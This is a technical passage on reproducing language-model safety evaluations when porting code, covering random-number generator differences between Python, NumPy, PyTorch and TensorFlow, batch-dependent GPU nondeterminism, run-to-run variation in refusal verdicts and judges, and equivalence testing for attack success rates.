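A port could reproduce every random integer correctly and still select different test prompts because its sampling function uses the integers differently. In Chromium's copy of Python's `random` module, for example, `random.sample` uses one of two algorithms, depending on the sizes of the list and the sample. To select 100 prompts, it uses one algorithm if the list has at most 1,045 entries and the other if the list is longer.

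### How the two generators work

The Mersenne Twister's state consists of 624 words and an index that marks which word to use next. After using the last word, the generator computes a new set from the old one and resets the index. It scrambles the bits of each word slightly before returning it. If this state is copied to another correct implementation, that implementation should produce the same raw words from then on.

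Philox, the counter-based generator mentioned earlier, stores only a *key*, which stays fixed, and a *counter*, which goes up by one each time. It scrambles the two together into a block of four numbers. The common 32-bit version, Philox 4x32-10, does this in ten rounds. Its key has 64 bits and its counter has 128, so the whole state fits in 24 bytes.

PyTorch and TensorFlow use the 32-bit version of the Philox random-number generator. NumPy only has a 64-bit version, whose blocks contain four 64-bit numbers. No choice of seed or state will make the two versions produce the same stream.

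### What Bertrand and colleagues tested

The usual advice for moving a generator between libraries is to copy its full state instead of its seed. Bertrand and colleagues gave this advice in their 2025 clustering study, writing that the state guarantees the same generator even in another library. They tested that claim in their 2026 study and found that it often fails.

Bertrand and colleagues used Python 3.11.2, NumPy 2.3.2, PyTorch 2.8.0 and TensorFlow 2.20.0 on an Intel Xeon processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics card. For the Mersenne Twister, they compared each library with the original C program, first using seed 42 and then using the full state that the C program had computed from 42. The original Philox code has no seeding function, so they set the key and counter directly and compared the output with three published test cases.

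They then looked for fixes that users could make without changing a library's source code. The table shows whether each library matched the original.

| Generator and output | Same seed | Same state | After a repair by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mersenne Twister, NumPy's older interface | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Mersenne Twister, NumPy's newer interface | No | Yes | Yes, also from the seed |
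| Mersenne Twister, Python fractions | No | Yes | Not needed with the state |
| Mersenne Twister, Python integers | No | No | Yes, with the state |
| Mersenne Twister, PyTorch integers | No | No | Yes |
| Mersenne Twister, PyTorch fractions | No | No | No |
| Philox, NumPy | Not tested | No | Yes |
| Philox, TensorFlow | Not tested | No | Yes |
| Philox, PyTorch | Not tested | No | No |

Only NumPy's older interface matched the original from the seed alone. Its newer interface computes the state from a seed differently, and matching the original requires an undocumented function, `legacy_seeding`. With the full state, Python's fractions and all of NumPy's Mersenne Twister output matched.

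Transferring a state between libraries takes work because each library saves and restores states only in its own format. PyTorch, for example, saves 5,056 bytes, about twice the size of the original state, because it includes undocumented extra data. Python's saved state can also include a spare number, because its `gauss` function generates normally distributed numbers in pairs and keeps the second for the next call. Copying only the 624 words and the index can therefore lose a number that the original script was about to use.

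### Python's integers are not a bug

When Bertrand and colleagues gave Python the original state and called `randint(0, 2**32 - 1)`, they expected the first raw word, 1608637542, but got the third, 4083286876. They attribute this to a fundamental flaw in Python that unintentionally raises the upper bound by one, and they advise users to lower the bound to `2**32 - 2`.

Python's `randint` adds one to the upper bound intentionally. In Chromium's copy of the code, `randint(a, b)` includes both end points but calls `randrange(a, b+1)`, which excludes its upper end, so adding one keeps $b$ in the range. That copy comes from a newer Python than the 3.11.2 used in the study, but the ordinary rejection sampling it performs accounts for the numbers that Bertrand and colleagues print.

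The range from 0 to $2^{32}-1$ contains $n = 2^{32}$ values. To choose among them, Python asks for as many random bits as it takes to write $n$ itself in binary, which is 33, and rejects any result that is $n$ or more. A word has only 32 bits, so 33 bits require two words. The Chromium copy of the C code uses the whole first word $w_1$ and only the top bit of the second word $w_2$:

$$r = w_1 + 2^{32}\left\lfloor \frac{w_2}{2^{31}} \right\rfloor$$

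Python accepts $r$ only if that top bit is 0, which means $w_2$ is below 2,147,483,648. The first two words from the original state are 1608637542 and 3421126067. The second is too large, so Python discards both. The next two are 4083286876 and 787846414. Here the second is small enough, so Python returns the first, 4083286876, as in the study.

The second integer that Bertrand and colleagues report, 670094950, also fits. Python rejects the third and fourth pairs because their second words are 3348747335 and 2563451924. It accepts the fifth pair, whose second word is 1914837113, and returns that pair's first word, which is 670094950.

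Bertrand and colleagues' run with Python's own seeding provides a separate check. With seed 42, the first five words are 2746317213, 478163327, 107420369, 3184935163 and 1181241943. By the same rule, Python should accept the first pair, reject the second and then return the fifth word if the sixth is small enough. The run returned 2746317213 followed by 1181241943.

The paper doesn't explain why its repair works. Lowering the bound by one leaves $2^{32}-1$ possible values, a count that fits in 32 bits, so Python needs only one word per attempt. But the repaired call can never return 4294967295, the largest 32-bit integer. If that word comes up, which happens about once in 4.3 billion draws, Python rejects it and draws another, so the two sequences no longer match. `getrandbits(32)` avoids the problem by returning each raw word unchanged.

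Python's developers already knew about the extra bit. Hammel (2019) reported in *_randbelow_with_getrandbits function inefficient with powers of two* that when the range is a power of two, Python rejects about one candidate per call on average. For $2^{32}$ values, it therefore uses an average of four words per integer instead of one. The waste also affects running time. When another user, abo (2021), replaced `randrange(2**32)` with `getrandbits(32)` in a program, the program ran 1.4 times as fast in Python 3.

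Peters (2019) told Hammel he would leave the function alone, and noted that a proposed change would alter results in some cases. Hettinger (2019) agreed and closed the report, adding that anyone who cares about speed can call `getrandbits` directly. Their decision helps people who need to repeat old experiments, because a faster method would have changed the integers that existing seeds produce.

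### PyTorch's skipped integers and different fractions

PyTorch's integers followed a more regular pattern. When drawing integers below $2^{32}$ with seed 42, PyTorch returned the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth raw words. Bertrand and colleagues correctly observe that PyTorch uses two words per integer, but they call the result incorrect and suspect a fundamental flaw.

An excerpt of PyTorch's source code, published by Graph Technology Developers, shows a reason for the pattern. PyTorch draws 64 bits instead of 32 once the range reaches $2^{28}$, about 268 million. Keeping only a remainder makes some integers more likely than others, and according to a comment in the code, a skew of roughly 5% is allowed for smaller ranges. Just below $2^{28}$, some integers correspond to 17 32-bit words and others to 16, so some are about 6% more likely. Drawing 64 bits makes the bias negligible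 for larger ranges.

PyTorch puts the first word in the upper half of the 64-bit number and the second in the lower half. Dividing by $2^{32}$ and keeping the remainder therefore leaves only the second word. Bertrand and colleagues found a fix that supports this explanation. They asked PyTorch for 64-bit integers, split each into two halves, and recovered the original words in the right order.

The skipping should therefore disappear for smaller ranges, as in the example with ten prompts. Whether it occurs also depends on the PyTorch version. In an older copy of the source on Gemfury, a package-hosting site, the switch to 64 bits happens at $2^{32}$. A script that draws integers below one billion would use one word per integer under the old rule and two under the new one.

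PyTorch's fractions differ from the original for another reason. The original program divides the whole word by $2^{32}$, so the word's upper bits matter most. PyTorch keeps only the lowest 24 bits and divides by $2^{24}$:

$$\frac{1608637542}{2^{32}} \approx 0.37454 \qquad \frac{1608637542 \bmod 2^{24}}{2^{24}} \approx 0.88227$$

These are the two fractions that seed 42 gave at the start, and both come from the same raw word. (Bertrand and colleagues describe a 23-bit mask, but that would keep every fraction below 0.5.)

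They classify this difference as one users cannot repair. They got the expected fractions by building them from repaired integers, but this replaces PyTorch's function and doesn't change the parts of PyTorch that call the original internally. They also argue that PyTorch's method changes the statistical properties of the numbers. It does make them coarser, with about 16.8 million possible values, but a standard single-precision number has only 24 bits of precision. PyTorch's choice looks like a reasonable design that its documentation should describe.

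Requesting double precision also changes the draws. Graph Technology Developers' *from Class*, another excerpt from the source, shows that PyTorch then takes 64 bits per fraction, so a port that stores the same quantity in double precision will use up the stream at a different rate.

Bertrand and colleagues check whether a generator agrees with the original C program. That standard suits an audit, but a port of a safety experiment must match the library the original experiment used. If the published attack used PyTorch, the port has to reproduce PyTorch's 0.88227, not the 0.37454 that a textbook Mersenne Twister returns. In the PyTorch forum thread *How does torch.rand() sample from uniform distribution?*, a programmer writing a machine-learning framework in Rust had this problem. The programmer's raw words already matched PyTorch's, but the programmer could not find the code that turned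 them into fractions.

### Philox on a graphics card

NumPy's Philox matched none of the three published test cases at first, because NumPy increases the counter before producing a block and the original code increases it afterwards. With the counter set one step back, all three matched. TensorFlow returned only the first and third numbers of each block. Bertrand and colleagues recovered the missing ones by requesting 64-bit integers and splitting them, as they did with PyTorch's integers.

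PyTorch's version was the only one they could not repair. It lets the user set the key but only half of the 128-bit counter, because it reserves the other half for dividing work among the graphics card's threads. They could therefore set up only one published test case, in which the key and counter are both zero. In that test, PyTorch's first number matched the second number in the reference block, and none of its other numbers matched any in the block.

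According to one analysis, PyTorch starts one thread for each random number requested and gives each thread its own position in the counter. Five numbers requested in one call therefore come from five threads, while five requested one at a time all come from the first thread, at successive counter values. The two sets differ after the first number, so a port can get different draws from the same seed just by processing its prompts in larger batches.

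Bertrand and colleagues ask why each thread returns only the second number in its block of four. A 64-bit draw would explain that too, because they again requested integers below $2^{32}$, which keeps only the lower half of each draw. The unused numbers may result from requesting only a few at a time, since in the GPU code on Gemfury one thread can fill several places in a large array.

PyTorch's code for generating random numbers on a GPU limits the number of threads according to how many processors the GPU has. Once an array is large enough to reach that limit, the GPU model can affect which random number each element gets, even with the same PyTorch version and seed.

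### Whether the generator changes the result

Different numbers are a nuisance when porting code, but it would be a bigger problem if one library's generator were worse than another's and biased the results. In *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies*, Antunes (2025) compared generators by running BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, on 896 streams from each of eight generators. These were versions of the Mersenne Twister, Philox and PCG (NumPy's default) from machine-learning libraries, and their original C versions.

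About 30% of the PCG and Philox streams failed at least one test. Antunes presents this as a challenge to the claim that these generators pass BigCrush, but his own correction for multiple testing largely removes the problem. BigCrush produces about 160 results, and a perfect generator has a 0.2% chance of a suspicious value on each. The probability of at least one is

$$1-(1-0.002)^{160} \approx 27.4\%$$

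The expected number of failures per stream is $160 \times 0.002 = 0.32$. Antunes measured between 0.32 and 0.38 for every version of PCG and Philox. The original and NumPy versions of both had no extreme failures, which are those with probabilities below $10^{-15}$.

The original Mersenne Twister and PyTorch's version failed the same two tests of linear complexity on every stream, which reflects a weakness in the algorithm itself. NumPy's version failed only one of the two, and Antunes could not explain the difference. Bertrand and colleagues found that NumPy returns exactly the same output as the original from the same state, so the cause is probably in how the experiment extracted or converted NumPy's numbers.

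He also reports that TensorFlow, PyTorch and NumPy's Mersenne Twister "consistently" failed two other tests that the originals passed, but his averages suggest that these failures were much rarer. For TensorFlow, the averages imply 35 extreme failures in total across 896 streams. This may point to a fault in some streams, but it is weak evidence that a typical experiment is affected.

In a second study, *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results in stochastic simulations*, Antunes (2025) tested the effect on results directly by running four programs 30 times with each of seven generators. Three were linear congruential generators, an old and simple type, with bad, middling and good settings. The others were the Mersenne Twister, PCG, Philox and the standard C generator.

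| Program and measure | Bad linear generator | Middling and good linear generators | Other four generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition in NumPy, accuracy | 94.42% | About 97.4–97.5% | About 97.4–97.5% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart, average reward (maximum 500) | 9.37 | About 72 | 285–328 |

In the third program, an epidemic simulation, only the bad generator changed the height and timing of the peak. The fourth, a digit recogniser in C++, showed no significant differences.

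No program's results differed significantly among the Mersenne Twister, PCG and Philox. A port that replaces one of these with another should therefore produce different individual runs but a similar average. The tests covered only small programs, and 30 runs cannot rule out small effects. The pole-balancing result also shows that a generator can do well on most tasks and badly on one. Antunes did not test language models or attacks on them, though nothing in his results suggests that swapping one mainstream generator for another would bias an attack success rate.

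### What a porter can do

Someone porting code who needs the same numbers can check each step separately, starting with the generator's raw output words. A *known-answer test* runs a generator from a fixed starting point and compares its output with published values. For example, a CPython test in *Remove size restrictions on getrandbits() and randbytes()* sets the seed to 1234567, generates a number about two billion bits long and compares its first and last 100 bits with stored values.

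The original Philox code comes with a file of known answers. For Philox 4x32-10 with the key and counter all zero, the first block, in hexadecimal, is `6627e8d5 e169c58d bc57ac4c 9b00dbd8`. A port should also pass the case where every bit is 1 and especially the one based on the digits of pi, because a port that swapped the two halves of the key by mistake would still pass the first two.

Once the raw words match, the porter can copy the conversion that the original experiment used. This code checks NumPy's first two words against the original Mersenne Twister and then converts the words as PyTorch does on a CPU:

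```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.RandomState(42)
words = rng.randint(0, 2**32, size=5, dtype=np.int64)
assert words[:2].tolist() == [1608637542, 3421126067]

torch_style = (words % 2**24) / 2**24
# 0.88227, 0.91500, 0.38286, 0.95931, 0.39045
```

The five results are the fractions that Bertrand and colleagues obtained from PyTorch with seed 42.

It is usually easier to avoid the chain by publishing the random choices themselves, such as the identifiers of the 100 test requests, the starting point of each attack and the initial weights of a small model. Jebreel and colleagues do this for their training subsets with the shared file described earlier. A port in any language can read such a file, and the file stays valid if a library later changes its sampling method. Saving the generator's state is still useful for resuming a run in the same version of the same library.

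For a random search, authors can save the sequence of draws to a file, labelled by prompt and purpose, and the port can read them instead of calling a generator. The file should contain the final fractions or integers, because raw generator output would still need the right conversion. Replaying the draws also tests whether the port takes the same steps as the original. If the original used 40 draws on a prompt and the port needs a 41st, the steps differ, even if both attacks succeed.

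A port cannot always reproduce the original random numbers. NumPy's Philox generator does not give PyTorch's GPU stream, and an experiment may draw too many random numbers on the GPU to store. Authors can sometimes generate the important ones on the CPU and copy them to the GPU. For the rest, anyone porting the code should expect different results on individual prompts and compare scores over several seeds.

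## Variation that no seed controls

A program can use the right seed, separate streams and even a saved file of random draws, and still give different results on two runs. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) reports sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. At that temperature a model always picks its highest-scoring candidate for the next word (*greedy decoding*), so there are no random draws to seed. The company still got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

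### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions as *floating-point numbers*, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Language models often use a coarse 16-bit format called BF16. The next number it can store after 1 is 1.0078125, and the computer rounds anything in between to the nearer of the two.

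Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to push the total up to the next step. If the 1 comes earlier, each small number is too small to have any effect:

$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \to 1.0078125 \qquad (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \to 1$$

FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same answer for both orders here because its steps are much finer. Order can still change the last digit of other FP32 sums, such as that of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, and longer sums have more places where this can happen. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers that should total zero in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different results.

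### How the batch size changes the order

Ordinary text generation rarely involves an operation whose result depends on the order in which a GPU's cores finish. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that a common explanation for the variation, given by Yuan and colleagues, is wrong for ordinary text generation. That explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the additions follow that order. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

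The company attributes the variation mainly to batch size. A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. With a large batch, a kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial totals. A prompt processed alone can therefore get slightly different scores from the same prompt processed with 31 others.

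On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. Researchers who run a model on their own machine have more control, but removing a prompt from the test set or resuming after a crash can still change the batches. This resembles the coupling described earlier, although it involves no random-number stream.

### From a near-tie to a different reply

Rounding differences usually change the model's next *token* (a word or piece of a word) only when the two most probable candidates have nearly equal probabilities. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model chooses each token based on the text so far, so one different token can change everything after it. In the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 replies were identical for the first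 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's top choices at 32,640 positions when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 positions (0.19%), all among the 1,405 where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing, which suggests that batching caused the changes. In a separate comparison of number formats, they counted 320 changes with BF16, 45 with the finer 16-bit format FP16 and none with FP32.

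Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five models, counting only up to the first difference in each reply. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of maths problems, the rate was 0.48%. If every token had that chance of changing, independently of the others, the probability of at least one change in a 200-token reply would be

$$1-(1-0.0048)^{200} \approx 62\%$$

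A test that covers only one batch size or text length can make a non-deterministic set-up look deterministic. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions, but a batch of 32 changed it at none. With 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes had any effect.

### How far scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. One model they tested was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. In BF16, more than 90% of its replies to a set of 500 maths problems differed between set-ups, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 1.04 percentage points. An average over many prompts can therefore be fairly stable even when nearly all the individual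 replies vary. On a contest with just 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9.15 points, or nearly three problems. In FP32, only 2.2% of the replies to the larger set differed, and the standard deviation fell to 0.12 points on that set and zero on the contest.

Batching seems to affect refusals less than it affects long chains of reasoning. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Changing the batch conditions altered the automatic scorer's label in 0.51% of safety tests. Kadadekar then read 63 suspected changes and judged only 17 genuine, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as giving a reworded refusal a different label. A test of 15 models found rates from zero to 2.39%, but these rates came from automatic scoring and probably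 include similar errors.

Kadadekar also reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before. With vLLM's normal settings, 22 labels changed again. With kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, no labels or text changed. This is good evidence that batching caused those changes. Kadadekar chose cases already known to be unstable, so 22 in 55 is not a general rate.

### What a fix costs

*Batch-invariant kernels* add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman replies were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short replies with vLLM's defaults and 42 seconds with the faster of the company's deterministic versions, an increase of 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about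 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, another program for running language models.

*Vosti* (2026) lists vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek among the production systems with related modes. In vLLM, users turn the mode on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the mode as beta and lists the supported hardware and the models its developers have tested.

The slowdown can be greater on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test with ten ordinary requests and one that needed a repeatable reply. Total output fell by 56% because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. *LLM-42* proposes keeping the fast kernels and checking the resulting tokens with a deterministic calculation. Chu and colleagues reduce the checking further by recalculating only near-ties, which made up 18.56% of tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. But *CoRun* (2026) shows that *LLM-42*'s method loses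 its speed advantage as more requests need repeatable replies, and in a safety evaluation all of them usually do.

Researchers can also run the whole model in FP32. According to Yuan and colleagues, this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies differed between set-ups.

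These methods may not reproduce an old result. If the original experiment used BF16 and ordinary kernels, a rerun in FP32 may give the same reply every time and still differ from the published one. The methods help people who later repeat the new run.

### What PyTorch promises

PyTorch does not guarantee completely reproducible results across releases, individual commits or platforms, according to its documentation. A CPU and a GPU may also give different results from the same seed. The documentation does list steps for reducing variation on one platform and device with one PyTorch release.

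The main step is to call `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, which makes PyTorch use deterministic algorithms where it has them and stop with an error at any known nondeterministic operation it cannot replace. Image models may need a further setting. NVIDIA's cuDNN library can time several ways of computing a convolution, a basic operation in many image models, and keep the fastest. Small timing differences can then change the choice on the next run, even on the same machine. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` prevents this but may slow the program.

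These settings only make an operation repeatable when its inputs are the same. A batch of 8 and a batch of 32 are different inputs, so the same prompt can still get different scores in each. Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of batch size, but a new GPU or PyTorch version can still change the result. A researcher who wants identical output therefore also needs to keep the hardware and software fixed.

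PyTorch's deterministic setting matters especially for attacks that use *gradients*, which measure how a small change in the input would change the model's output. Calculating them requires a backward pass through the model. Thinking Machines Lab names the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used attention method, as a common operation that runs much faster if the order of addition can vary. A gradient-based attack could therefore take a different path on each run even if the batch never changes.

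### Refusals that change from run to run

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often repeated runs give different safety verdicts. Four open models answered 876 harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar collection, AdvBench, without any jailbreak. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or complied. The table shows the percentage of requests that received more than one verdict across the five seeds at a given temperature.

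| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

The seed has no effect on greedy decoding, so the five seeds at temperature 0 amount to five repeats of the same run. Larsen ran the models in vLLM with a batch size of 32 and no determinism settings. The replies still varied between repeats, with Llama giving five identical replies to 73.4% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%. Larsen thinks rounding in batched inference is the likely cause of the variation. That fits the evidence above, but he did not test it by rerunning the requests with batch-invariant kernels.

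The judge, Claude, also added variation because Larsen left it at its default temperature of 1.0. Among requests with five identical replies, Claude gave mixed verdicts on 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0 came from the judge alone. If the same rates applied to all 876 requests, the judge would account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes and one or two of Llama's roughly 45. These are rough estimates, because requests that always get the same reply may be unusually easy or hard to judge. The 7.8% average probably overstates how often the models' own behaviour changed, and by different amounts for different models.

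The amount of variation also depends on the mix of requests. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies received the most common verdict. By this measure, 89.3% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. A test set without copyright requests would probably look much more stable.

### Whether three replies are enough

Larsen also tested how well a single reply represents repeated runs, but only for Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The verdict on one randomly chosen reply matched the most common verdict among all 20 replies 92.5% of the time. The 20 replies span four temperatures, whereas most evaluations use one. The table also gives the match rate at each temperature, measured against the most common verdict among five replies.

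| Replies used | All temperatures | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

The paper's conclusion recommends at least three replies per request for 95% reliability. Its abstract, in a revision dated October 2026, instead recommends one reply at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The figures support the abstract, because three replies add little at temperature 0 and fall just short of 95% reliability at temperature 1.0.

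Even these figures are somewhat generous, because the replies being tested also help to decide the verdict they must match. At a fixed temperature, three replies make up most of the five. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 60% of the time and complies 40% of the time. The chance that most of three new replies are refusals is

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 64.8\%$$

A majority vote over three replies would be wrong about 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reply. Voting helps least on the borderline requests that cause most of the instability.

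A majority verdict can also hide rare failures. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the probability that it complies in none of three replies is $0.9^3$, or about 73%. With ten replies, the probability is still about 35%. An evaluation of rare failures should report how many times the model complied and how many replies were sampled. The number of runs needed to compare two implementations depends on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect.

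### Judges that vary or change

Replacing the judge can change a score more than repeating the experiment does. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude, label the same 35,005 replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5. Their labels matched on 89.1% of the replies. The Llama judge labeled 1,955 replies (5.6%) as full compliance and Claude labeled 2,915 (8.3%), about one and a half times as many.

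No simple correction would convert one judge's results into the other's. Claude judged more of Llama 3.1 8B's responses compliant than Llama 3.1 70B did, but its verdicts changed across the 20 runs on only 27.3% of requests, compared with 32% for Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts. This makes it harder to compare a jailbreak with a port of it that uses a different judge.

A keyword rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, but Kadadekar's scoring errors show that harmless rewording can change it. A language model used as the judge may be less sensitive to rewording, but its verdicts can vary even at temperature 0 if its inputs are batched differently. Researchers can measure this variation by saving the replies and having the judge label each one several times. Others can also apply a new judge to the saved replies without running the attack again.

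### When the model belongs to someone else

Researchers have the least control over models they can reach only through a company's servers. Some companies' interfaces do not accept a seed. Even when one does, the seed fixes the random draws but not the batch, so identical requests can still get different replies.

The company can also change the model without changing its name. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect a switch to a cheaper or less precise version. A single different reply is weak evidence of a switch, because Qwen3-235B gave 80 different replies to one request without any change to the model. *Beyond Reproducibility* itself compares token probabilities instead of finished text, which can reveal smaller differences. Outsiders can do this only if the company discloses them.

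Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun an experiment on it. Trying the same attack on the model's successor is a new experiment. If the success rate falls from 60% to 10%, better safety training could explain the drop just as well as an error in the original study. Saved replies let others check the judging and the arithmetic, but not whether the old model would produce those replies again.

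Larsen's comparison of four models depends on a hosted judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it has the same weakness as *Jailbreak Foundry*'s use of GPT-4o. His detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 8B used a judge that anyone can download and keep, so others can repeat that part for as long as they can run the judge.

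## Deciding whether two implementations agree

Sampling, batching and judges can all change a score, so even a faithful port will rarely match the original's attack success rate exactly. To judge a port, a researcher needs to know how large a gap chance alone can produce and how much data is needed to rule out a gap that matters.

### How large a gap chance can produce

The *standard error* of a score is roughly how far it typically falls from the value it would approach with unlimited data. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent cases, it is

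$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a success rate of 50% and 50 prompts, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. The gap between two independent runs has a larger standard error of $\sqrt{7.1^2 + 7.1^2} = 10$ points, because both runs vary. Two runs of identical code would differ by 10 points or more about 37% of the time, so a gap of that size is not evidence of a bug. Only gaps of about 20 points or more are unusual.

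| Cases per implementation | Standard error of one rate | Standard error of the gap | Range that holds 95% of chance gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 10.0 points | ±19.6 points |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | ±13.9 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 3.5 | ±6.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |

These figures are for a success rate of 50%, where the standard error is largest. The formula is unreliable near 0%. If an attack fails on all 50 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet an attack with a true success rate of 5.8% would have a 5% chance of failing on all 50.

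According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing evaluations, researchers have mostly reported scores without error bars, even though two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises researchers to print the standard error in parentheses beneath each score and to include the number of questions.

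### Why "no significant difference" does not show agreement

A significance test assumes that the two implementations have the same success rate, and rejects that assumption only if the observed gap would be surprising under it. Suppose the original succeeds on 50% of 50 prompts and the port on 36% of another 50. The 14-point gap has a standard error of 9.8 points, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −5 to 33 points, so the port could be as strong as the original or could be missing more than half of its successes.

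When a test uses fewer prompts, a real difference between two implementations is more likely to be statistically insignificant. A researcher who treated "no significant difference" as agreement could therefore get almost any port approved by testing it on very few prompts.

*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin $\delta$, the smallest gap that would matter, and starts by assuming that the true gap is at least that large. The implementations count as equivalent only if the data reject this assumption. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to reject a gap of $-\delta$ or lower and one to reject a gap of $+\delta$ or higher. If each has a 5% error rate, both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin:

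$$-\delta < \hat{\Delta} - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat{\Delta} + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \delta$$

Here $\hat{\Delta}$ is the measured gap and SE is its standard error. For the port above, the 90% interval runs from −2 to 30 points, so the port fails a test with a five-point margin. The data are inconclusive, so the port may still be correct.

Two methods can differ measurably and still be equivalent within a chosen margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) compares two training settings for a language model that classifies sentence sentiment. The accuracies differed by 0.84 points, with a 90% interval from 0.67 to 1.01. The difference is almost certainly real, but the settings are equivalent within a margin of two points. They fail the test with a margin of one point because the interval extends to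 1.01.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the margin. Knopov and Shvai recommend using the smallest difference that would change a practical decision, and fixing it before the experiment. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) instead sets the margin at twice a tolerance measured on the same scale. The margin for a port should also be smaller than the effects the port will be used to study. If a defence supposedly lowers an attack's success rate by six points, a port known only to be within ten points of the original is too imprecise to check that claim.

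### How many cases an equivalence test needs

Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of training runs that an equivalence test needs. It also works for independent test cases, with $p(1-p)$ as the variance of each case. For a five-point margin, a success rate of 50% and 80% power (an 80% chance of passing two implementations that are truly equal), each implementation needs

$$n \ge \frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 8.56}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}700$$

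The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and the 1.282 from the 80% power. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases, and a ten-point margin needs only about 430. The formula assumes the true gap is zero. If the port is really two points weaker, which is within the five-point margin, the test needs about 3,400 cases per implementation for the same power.

An equivalence test with too few cases fails even if the two scores are identical. At a success rate of 50%, a test with a five-point margin needs at least about 540 cases per implementation to pass. With 50 prompts per implementation, the smallest margin at which it can pass is about 16 points.

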